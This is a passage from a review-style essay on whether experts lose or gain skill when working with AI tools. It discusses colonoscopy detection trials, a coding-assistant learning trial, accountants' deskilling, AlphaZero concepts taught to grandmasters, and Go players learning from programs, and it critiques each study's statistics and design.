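If the problem is a habit of attention, it might go away once doctors stop using the tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant trial in Norway. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

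| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found more polyps while they had the tool. After it was removed, their detection rate was not significantly different from the starting rate. The raw rate was still higher, at 36.3%, partly because of which doctors did most of the examinations in the last phase. After adjusting for this, the odds of finding a polyp were only 1.03 times what they had been at the start. The experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed in any phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors declined because they were still using the tool on other days, and that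 such an effect may fade after the tool is removed.

The trial is reassuring, but it could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of detection after the tool was removed runs from 0.76 to 1.12 times the starting odds. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as far as in Poland. They also averaged about 174 examinations each in the last phase, so a dip over the first few weeks might not show in the total. The less experienced doctors' last phase fell on average almost two years after they joined. One might expect them to have improved in that time, so a flat result could hide some harm. However, the paper cites earlier work in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 procedures. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer without the tool at the end, too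 few to say much about them individually.

A Japanese study followed doctors for longer. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* summarises this study, in which Okumura and colleagues analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at a single centre. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not fall after the tool was introduced. Doctors who started with a rate of 25% or more got better at working without it, while those with lower rates stayed the same. Like the Polish doctors, they kept using the tool for some patients and not for others, so Pedersen's explanation for the Polish result doesn't account for the difference between the two countries. The Japanese doctors may have gained experience over the three years, which would offset a small loss of skill. Some of the researchers had also developed the tool.

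The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, when the tool was off. It suggests that the markers draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The researchers matched the two groups of patients but did not randomise them, so those examined without the tool may instead have been sicker. If the letter is right, the detection rate is the wrong measure to watch, because a doctor could keep it high by finding more tiny adenomas while missing the growths most likely to kill someone.

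There is also some evidence against never-skilling. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors in Kraków, some of whom had learned colonoscopy with a detection tool and some without. Those who had trained with the tool did better on later measures of quality. Six people are very few, but the result is plausible, because a marker on the screen can show beginners where to look and they can still study the tissue themselves.

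### Programmers learning a new library

An AI coding assistant can produce finished work as well as point things out. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at Anthropic to test how this affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a full correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

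The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. If the assistant made no difference, a gap that large would arise in about one in a hundred such trials. According to Anthropic's summary, the group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

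The quiz asked people to say what a piece of code does, answer questions about the ideas behind the library, and find and diagnose errors. The gap was widest on finding errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. Their explanation is plausible: people who worked without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves, which gave them practice at finding errors. Bainbridge's operators lost the same kind of practice when a computer kept the process steady for them.

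This is a case of never-skilling, since nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand. Twenty-nine of the 52 participants had been programming for seven years or more, and at every level of experience the people without the assistant scored higher on average. An expert can therefore fail to learn something new in her own field while keeping her older skills, which will cover less and less of the work if the field changes quickly.

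How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the participants into six patterns of use. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and took 22 minutes. Four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% in 19.5 minutes. Four who repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix their mistakes scored lowest, averaging 24%, and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes. But participants chose how to work, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been stronger programmers to begin with, so the trial doesn't show that the others would have learned more by copying them.

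The trial also provides little evidence about what happens over months. Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, they were crowd workers paid a flat fee and told to work fast, and some might have caught up later. But programmers in 2026 often hand entire tasks to agents and type far fewer questions than these participants did. Shen and Tamkin expected a greater loss in that setting, because working out what to ask had made some people think about the problem. It has also become hard to observe programmers working unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite explicit warnings.

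### Accountants without their software

Unlike the colonoscopy studies and the coding trial, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) covers a system that people had relied on for many years. For more than a decade, accountants at a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees had used specialised software to track fixed assets such as equipment, including how much value these lost each year and how to report them for tax. The software followed rules that people had written and involved no AI. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did not automate this work, so the accountants had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet.

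The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo's report. The people involved told the researchers that the work was cumbersome and that they thought mistakes were likely. The researchers call this latent deskilling because it stays hidden as long as the software works. The company hadn't noticed because nobody there had needed to know whether the accountants could still do the calculations.

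The evidence comes from 18 interviews with 16 people, two of whom worked for the software's maker. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the old system, and two of those three worked directly on fixed assets. The researchers had no test of anyone's skills from before the software arrived, so they relied on what people remembered. Some of what looked like forgetting may also have been the ordinary trouble of learning a new program. Still, people had little obvious reason to exaggerate their own incompetence to a stranger, and the case covers a longer period than any experiment has.

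Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues later explained how such a loss can reinforce itself in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The more people rely on software that works, the more they assume that all is well. They then pay less attention to what the software is doing, put less effort into maintaining their own competence, and check its results less carefully. As their competence drops, they have to rely on the software even more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". All of this can happen without the workers or their managers noticing.

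Automation does not always cause deskilling. The 2018 paper mentions a study of business software that found none. It also cites research by Orellana in which people lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system, and performed well as a result. This works while the system is running and correct, but it leaves people in the position of the engineer who knows where EchoNext's data came from and can't read an ECG.

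### Lost skill and lost oversight

The case for never-skilling now rests on a randomised trial, though a small one that measured only the first hour. The case for deskilling is weaker than its publicity suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, bases its findings on nine main studies. Only the Polish one measured how doctors perform unaided after a period of using AI, and Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm is. He selected the studies alone and did not aim for completeness, and the Norwegian trial is not among the nine. Adding it makes the results more mixed. One study of experienced doctors found a drop while they were still using a tool, another found no clear change after the tool was removed, and a third found no decline over three years of continued use.

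Better data may be slow to arrive. AI companies can see how people use their products, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records show people using the skills they already have and reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. A company can count how often a programmer asks for code, but it can't tell from that whether she could have written the code herself or would notice a fault in it. Controlled experiments can test this, but only on small groups for short periods. The paper states that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

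Even a good measurement of how much unaided skill people lose would not show whether they also get worse at overseeing the system. The two abilities are close in colonoscopy, because a doctor can catch a polyp that the tool has missed only by searching for it herself. But neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how many of the tool's misses the doctors caught, or how often they rejected a correct marker. The closest evidence is from the eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. According to Levartovsky and Kopylov's letter, doctors who had the tool also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often, but they did so while the tool was running, which could happen without any loss of skill. The coding quiz comes closer in one respect, since it asked people to find errors, but the errors were in quiz questions, and nobody had to decide whether to trust a working system.

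Teaching can replace missing knowledge but may do little for missing attention, so it matters which one an expert has lost. After 27 years, the Polish doctors surely still knew what an adenoma looks like. If they found fewer because they had become used to waiting for a marker, a course on new visual patterns extracted from the software would not make them search harder. Regular days without the tool would probably help more. The programmers who had let the assistant write their code lacked knowledge that somebody could have taught them, and they would have needed it before they could understand anything more advanced that the assistant had learned.

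## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

A course can replace missing knowledge only if there is something to teach and the experts can learn it. Premises 2 and 3 are that both conditions hold for knowledge extracted from an AI system. The fullest test of these premises so far comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, and taught them to four of the best players in the world. The players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards.

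### What only the machine knows

AlphaZero, built by the company now called Google DeepMind, was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. The same design also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and in each game it beat the strongest existing program, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position (its policy) and estimates who is winning. Monte Carlo tree search then follows the promising moves and likely replies several steps ahead, using the network to choose which branches to explore further.

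AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for its rival Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A program that wins while looking at so many fewer positions must be better at judging them or at choosing which to look at, and people might be able to learn some of that judgement. (AlphaZero is no longer the leader. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) gives that place to Stockfish 18, which now evaluates positions with a neural network too.)

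Schut and colleagues write M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. The overlap, M∩H, includes the many human chess concepts that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found inside the network, although nobody had put them there. H−M is the knowledge only humans have. For example, human players routinely take advantage of an opponent who is tired or short of time, whereas AlphaZero trained to play the best move and not to exploit such weaknesses. M−H is the knowledge only machines have. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

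Been Kim, one of the researchers, had argued for this kind of work in a keynote, summarised in ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*. She wanted a language, even an imperfect one, through which people could learn from machines. For premise 2 to hold, M−H must contain something that people can use. H−M also matters to oversight because it includes reasons an overseer may have that the system lacks, such as a heart murmur that EchoNext cannot detect.

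### A concept as a direction

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, every unit produces a number, called an activation. Layer 19, the last in the network's main body, has 16,384 units, so it turns each position into a list z of 16,384 activations. A concept is another list v of the same length, which gives each unit a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, v is a direction, and the score measures how far a position lies along it. In Carter and Nielsen's font model, the direction along which letters get bolder is the same kind of vector.

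If people already know a concept, they can label positions that contain it and look for a v that gives those positions high scores. Nobody can label a concept that no human has. Schut and colleagues therefore used AlphaZero's own preferences in place of labels. From any starting position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept explains the preference, its score should be higher at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of a rejected one. In symbols, the task is to

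minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T,

where zₜ⁺ holds the activations t moves into the chosen line, zₜ⁻ holds those t moves into the rejected line, and T is the length of the line. The quantity ‖v‖₁, known as the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights with their minus signs removed. Keeping it small forces most weights to exactly zero, which leaves only the units that the concept needs.

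Suppose a layer had just three units, with activations of 5, 2 and 1 in the chosen line and 3, 2 and 4 in the rejected one, and the score had to be at least 1 higher in the chosen line. A weight of 1/2 on the first unit would achieve this with a norm of 1/2. A weight of −1/3 on the third unit would achieve it with a norm of only 1/3, so the method would use that weight and set the others to zero. The concept would then amount to keeping the third unit's activation low. Without a minimum gap, a list of zeros would satisfy the formula above and have the smallest norm of all, so the real procedure must imply some such margin.

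The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it might have chosen between them arbitrarily. Many vectors fit a single pair, so they added rejected lines that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on. Each adds more inequalities and makes it less likely that v mixes several unrelated ideas. The method assumes that a concept is a direction in the network. Earlier research has found many concepts of this form, but the method would miss any that are not.

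Once they had a vector, the researchers searched for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They call these positions prototypes of the concept and used them as the puzzles. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are lined up against an exposed black king. Most players would press the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to White's back row and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes several moves and lets Black regroup, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

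### Is it new, and can anyone learn it?

Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they represent ideas that every strong player knows or fit only a single position. To find more useful ones, Schut and colleagues began with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. With that gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% in a match between the two. The researchers looked for concepts only in positions where the two versions preferred different moves, because they reasoned that these differences came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

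The researchers chose which layers to study by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. They fed both sets through the network and measured the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it covers. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human ones. By the same measure, the positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games (728 against 730), so the extra directions arose inside the network. Rank is only a rough guide, because an extra direction may not correspond to a useful idea.

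Each candidate then had to pass a test of teachability, in which the pupil was another neural network. For this the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the final version's favourite move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes by minimising

Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)),

where πₜ(x) and πₛ(x) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each move in position x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The researchers then counted how often the student preferred the teacher's move in prototypes it had not seen, so it couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

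After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level on that concept that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further rounds of self-play. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. However, the students trained on a concept also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions. Some of their gain must therefore have been general chess skill, perhaps because the prototypes were better teaching material.

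The last filter concerns novelty. The researchers took the directions that best summarise the activations from human games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild v by adding together multiples of k directions from one set or the other. The novelty score is

minᵦ ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − minᵧ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where uᵢʰ are the human directions, uᵢᵃ are AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the multiples that give the closest fit. Each half of the formula is the error that remains after the best attempt. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games supply better ingredients for the concept than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score stayed positive for every value of k they tried.

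Teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates, and novelty removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of a thousand vectors, about 17 would survive both.

The novelty filter estimates H from the games people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters know many ideas that rarely appear in games, because their opponents avoid them or a simpler move is good enough. A concept could therefore pass the filter and still be familiar to every grandmaster who saw it. The filters do establish that the vectors carry information that a weaker network lacks and can learn. The test with grandmasters had to determine whether this is also true of people.

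### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess. All four have held some kind of world title. The scores were published without the players' names.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In Phase 1 they tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In Phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In Phase 3 they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They wrote down their thoughts throughout. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and AlphaZero's moves came with no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the Phase 1 puzzles twice, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

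| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |

These counts come from the journal article. They match the percentages in the same team's preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), with one unimportant exception. The preprint gives the last player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal article lists 7 of 15 but still prints a gain of 6%, which fits the preprint's figure.

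A second slip, in the standard error, matters more. Players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson than before it. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which is about how much chance would typically shift it. The gain would then be seven times its standard error, and luck would be a very unlikely explanation. But they also report that scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Results that scattered cannot produce a standard error below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error. This still passes the usual test of significance by a modest margin, but the calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent even though the results came from only four players.

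The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, an improvement that could easily be luck. Leaving out a study's best result is unfair, though, and all four players improved. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

### A concept that one player learned

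One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a certain concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles the grandmaster missed, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural move that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, which encourages Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. White has used two moves to get it there, but Black's pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, which slightly weakens the shelter around the black king.

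Several moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the rough piece values that beginners learn, this trades nine points for six. White then continues developing pieces instead of attacking immediately. The sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, but loses if the pawn is on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push and sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Players learn early to keep such pawns on their starting squares. The grandmaster missed this idea too. After seeing the solution, they commented that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square and protects a white pawn, and called the pawn push that follows "not natural".

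Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using small tactical threats to reach long-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand. They admit that it is not obvious what the two positions share, so they measured how the vector relates to concepts that people have already named. They found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. Every strong player knows both, so the new part would have to be how AlphaZero combines them and when it applies them.

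The Lichess post questions whether grandmasters were missing any concept. It suggests that players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they overlook one strong move deep in the analysis. The bishop puzzle depends on whether a queen sacrifice works several moves ahead. A grandmaster who understood how to provoke pawn moves could still miss the sacrifice, while AlphaZero's search would find it. If this is right, AlphaZero has an advantage in calculation, which grandmasters can't learn from a set of examples.

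The experiment with the student networks is a partial answer. The researchers compared the moves that teacher and student preferred before any search, so a network can learn to favour the right move in these positions without calculating. That doesn't prove that a person can, because a network with tens of thousands of units may recognise immediately what a person has to work out move by move.

In the post's terms, someone with domain understanding can say why the bishop should go to g5, and the grandmaster's comments on the queen move suggest some understanding of that kind. But the comments give ordinary chess reasons, and the player made them after seeing the answer. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which Kim co-wrote, takes the study as evidence that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", and argues that people need new words for what machines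 know. Without a word or a description, a grandmaster can pass the concept on only by showing someone else the same puzzles, and nobody can state it clearly enough to dispute it. Good descriptions remain hard to produce. In October 2026, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tested eight language models on explaining engines' moves and found that the models often relied on surface features of the position.

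### The concepts where scores did not rise

For five of the 13 concepts, the lesson brought no improvement. There are reasons to expect that some concepts would lie beyond human reach, though this result alone doesn't show that these five do. The researchers tested teachability on a network built exactly like the teacher network, so a concept could pass the test without being teachable to humans. They also took the concepts from the network's late layers, which may be the least similar to human thinking. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

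However, the scores cannot show which concepts were too hard. A player who solves one of four puzzles on a concept both before and after the lesson may have failed to grasp the idea, or may have grasped it and then met harder puzzles. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking as a possible cause of errors.

A player's score on a single concept is weak evidence of whether the player learned it. Suppose that every concept was equally learnable, and that the lesson raised a player's chance of solving any puzzle from 25% to 50%, close to the overall change in the study. With four puzzles before the lesson and four after, we would expect scores to rise on about eight or nine of 13 concepts, stay level on three and fall on two. The study found eight, three and two. Its results therefore match what we would expect if there were no difference between the concepts that players "learned" and those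 they "didn't". The player who went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two may have been no better taught than the others, only luckier.

### What else could explain the gain

The researchers divided the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3 at random, so the later ones were not systematically easier. But each player got only 12 to 16 puzzles per phase, so one player could have drawn an easier set in Phase 3.

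The more serious rival explanation is that the players learned from the test that the obvious move is probably wrong. By the end of Phase 2, each had seen at least a dozen positions, in which AlphaZero often rejected the natural move for a strange one. A player who noticed this would do better in Phase 3 without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players already search habitually for unobvious moves and are less open to such a hint than weaker players.

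That reply has some merit, but a grandmaster in a real game can't know that a position contains a surprise. After Phase 2, the grandmasters had good reason to expect one every time. The first grandmaster's score fits the rival explanation well. A player that strong who solved none of 12 puzzles was probably looking for the wrong sort of move and needed only to notice this to improve.

A control group would have helped to show whether learning the concepts caused the grandmasters' improvement. Other grandmasters could have studied surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts in the final test. If they had improved as much, the concepts would have played no part. Only the student networks had a comparison of roughly this kind. World-class players are hard to recruit, though, and a control group would have meant showing some of the four unrelated moves instead of teaching them the concepts.

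Studies with ordinary players can use better designs. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a test in which learners practised two basic chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. Some got useful explanations, some got placebo explanations, and some got none. The placebo group shows whether people do better just because they have something to read. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) has people solve 30 puzzles, some with a written strategy beside the board and some without, and rotates the conditions so that no group gets all the easy positions. Neither design tests knowledge that is new to grandmasters, but either could be adapted to do so. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles they used, so another team could run the missing comparison, but it could not repeat the extraction because AlphaZero's code and games remain private.

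Kramnik co-wrote *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, so at least one participant in the study knew the program well before he saw the first puzzle. If he had already absorbed some of its ideas, his gain would understate what a player new to the program could learn.

Premise 3 also requires that experts keep what they learn, but the study ended with Phase 3. Nobody retested the players a month later or checked whether the ideas appeared in their games. Bainbridge thought people remember best what they use often. Positions that call for one of these concepts may be rare, and a player who reaches one in a game will have no cue linking it to what they studied.

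### Agreement is not oversight

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a pupil has learned from a teacher, and since AlphaZero was far stronger than the players, its move was nearly always the better one. But the study could not measure whether the grandmasters could spot AlphaZero's mistakes, because a grandmaster who learned to copy it perfectly, mistakes included, would have scored 100%.

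In the preprint, one grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's choice to move a pawn to g4. A player who chose a different move because of such an objection would have lost the point, even if the objection was sound. The test therefore could not credit players for correctly disagreeing with AlphaZero, which is part of what makes an overseer useful.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a different way to check whether someone has grasped a machine's concept. The researcher shows them new positions and asks in which ones the machine would detect the concept. This would have separated players who had learned a specific idea from players who had only become suspicious of natural moves. But it would still measure how well players know the machine rather than how well they understand chess, because a grandmaster could predict when AlphaZero will consider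 a queen sacrifice and have no opinion about whether the sacrifice is good.

A test of oversight would need a system that is sometimes wrong and a way to tell when it is. The researchers already had most of this, since they had used two versions of AlphaZero of different strength. The weaker version could have proposed good and bad moves to the grandmasters, and the researchers could have used the stronger version or a modern engine to tell which were which. Half of the players would first have studied concepts that only the stronger version had learned. The researchers could then have counted how many bad moves and how many good moves each group rejected.

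Even a clear success would have been with a system that did not change while people studied it. AlphaZero dates from 2017 and the preprint from 2023, and few systems in daily use would stay unchanged that long. Chess also has a stronger engine to check answers against. When a patient has a low EchoNext score and no scan, the closest available check is the judgment of the cardiologist who took the course.

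## Watching, asking and decoding: other ways to learn from a system

The AlphaZero study needed private access to a program's internals and produced lessons for only four players. Experts can also learn from a system by watching it work, asking it questions if it handles language, or using a second model that translates its activations into words. The evidence is strongest for watching, because hundreds of professional Go players have done it and tournament records preserve their moves from before and after.

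### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Professionals used to improve by reviewing past games and discussing them with colleagues. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, its games gave professionals new moves to copy but didn't show what the moves were for. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, let players see its candidate moves in any position, its estimate of the chance of winning after each one, and the continuation it predicted.

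Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two dates to find out which kind of information helped. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and early 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's choice leaves a 55% chance and the player's move leaves 51%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly after Leela Zero came out. Nearly all of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, with no visible gain from the 51st to the 140th.

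Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning, not just its moves. Leela Zero never explained in words why a move was good, so "reasoning" here means its candidate moves, estimates and expected continuations. But a player can find the reason for a move in a continuation. For example, a player who thinks a suggested move fails to an obvious reply can play that reply on the screen and see how the program answers.

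South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players who were serving had little access to AI programs, which made them a useful comparison group. Their gap stayed roughly flat while the gap for other players shrank. This makes it less likely that all professionals were improving anyway. But the soldiers also had little time to study and could play in at most about one tournament a month, so they had less ordinary practice as well as less access to AI.

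Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, give an earlier date for the first public program stronger than any professional. They say it was Leela, after an update in February 2017, and they find that play began to improve straight afterwards. If they are right, players could already consult a strong program during eight of the months when, according to the 2021 study, they could see only AlphaGo's moves. Both studies still link the improvement to programs that players could run themselves.

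Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves, the first thirty from each of 24,973 professional games between 2015 and 2019. Before the update, the average move was 2.47 points worse than the program's best suggestion. Afterwards the gap was about 0.76 points (roughly 30%) smaller. Players more often chose the move the program rated best, and they made fewer errors of ten points or more. The gains were larger in the opening than later in the game. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. The researchers had no record of who used the programs, so younger players may have studied with them more, or learned more from the same amount of study.

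It makes sense that the opening improved most, because similar opening positions recur and players can use what they have studied. Positions in the middle of a game vary too much between games for that. This is discouraging for oversight, because an overseer's help is often most valuable in unusual cases.

### Did the players understand or memorise?

Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021. It scored the moves with KataGo, another program far stronger than any person. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply once such programs appeared.

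About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers excluded those moves, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Play also improved after the 20th move, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. It improved even on turns when the opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These results are hard to explain if players only copied long sequences, but they are weaker evidence against partial copying. A player may have memorised a program's second choice, or a standard sequence for one corner that still works when the rest of the board is new.

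The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in earlier games. This move had tended to come later as the records filled up, but after the programs appeared it came earlier. Before the programs, these new moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. Each game has only one such move out of 60, so most of the total improvement must have come from the others. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

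Another possibility is that players gained from the volume of feedback. Before 2017, a professional who wanted to know whether a move was good had to rely on colleagues' opinions and the result of the game. A program could grade every move in every game within seconds. A player who only noted where the estimate dropped, and then avoided similar moves, could improve a great deal without working out why those moves were bad. This explanation fits the timing just as well, because the same programs provided both the feedback and the continuations. The soldiers had neither, so their results can't settle the matter either. Shin Jin-seo, who was ranked first in the world in 2020, told an interviewer that he studied the programs' suggestions and that taking in the winning probability of each move was his new way to learn. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some players only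 the estimates and others the continuations as well.

The distinction matters outside Go because most fields can't supply feedback on that scale. A cardiologist can get hundreds of ECG readings graded in an evening only if each patient has also had a scan, or if she accepts EchoNext's score as the correct answer. If she accepts the score, she will learn the model's mistakes too. Like the AlphaZero study, the Go studies used a program to evaluate the players, so they can't show whether players picked up a program's mistakes.

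The players did get better at playing unaided, though. Choi and colleagues point out that professionals may not use programs during matches, so any improvement is in the players' own skill. Go is therefore good evidence that experts can learn from a system that far surpasses them. But the program never took over their job. Professionals who study with KataGo still have to find every move themselves during a match, whereas a cardiologist who works with EchoNext can see its score while she treats patients.

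### Asking the system to teach

A Go program can display moves but can't discuss them. A language model can, and Been Kim and four colleagues at Google DeepMind want to take advantage of this. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, they propose that a model should actively help people understand it, as a good teacher would. Their method has three components:

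- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore next without waiting for a question.
- Multi-turn interaction: the user's understanding develops over a long conversation, with room for follow-up questions and corrections.
- A mutual mental model: the model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and the user forms a better picture of how the model behaves.

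The third component sets the method apart from an ordinary explanation, whose writer has to guess what the reader already knows. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that might find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play, then set puzzles at the right level and answer questions about them. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study got the same kind of lesson whatever they already knew, and they couldn't ask questions.

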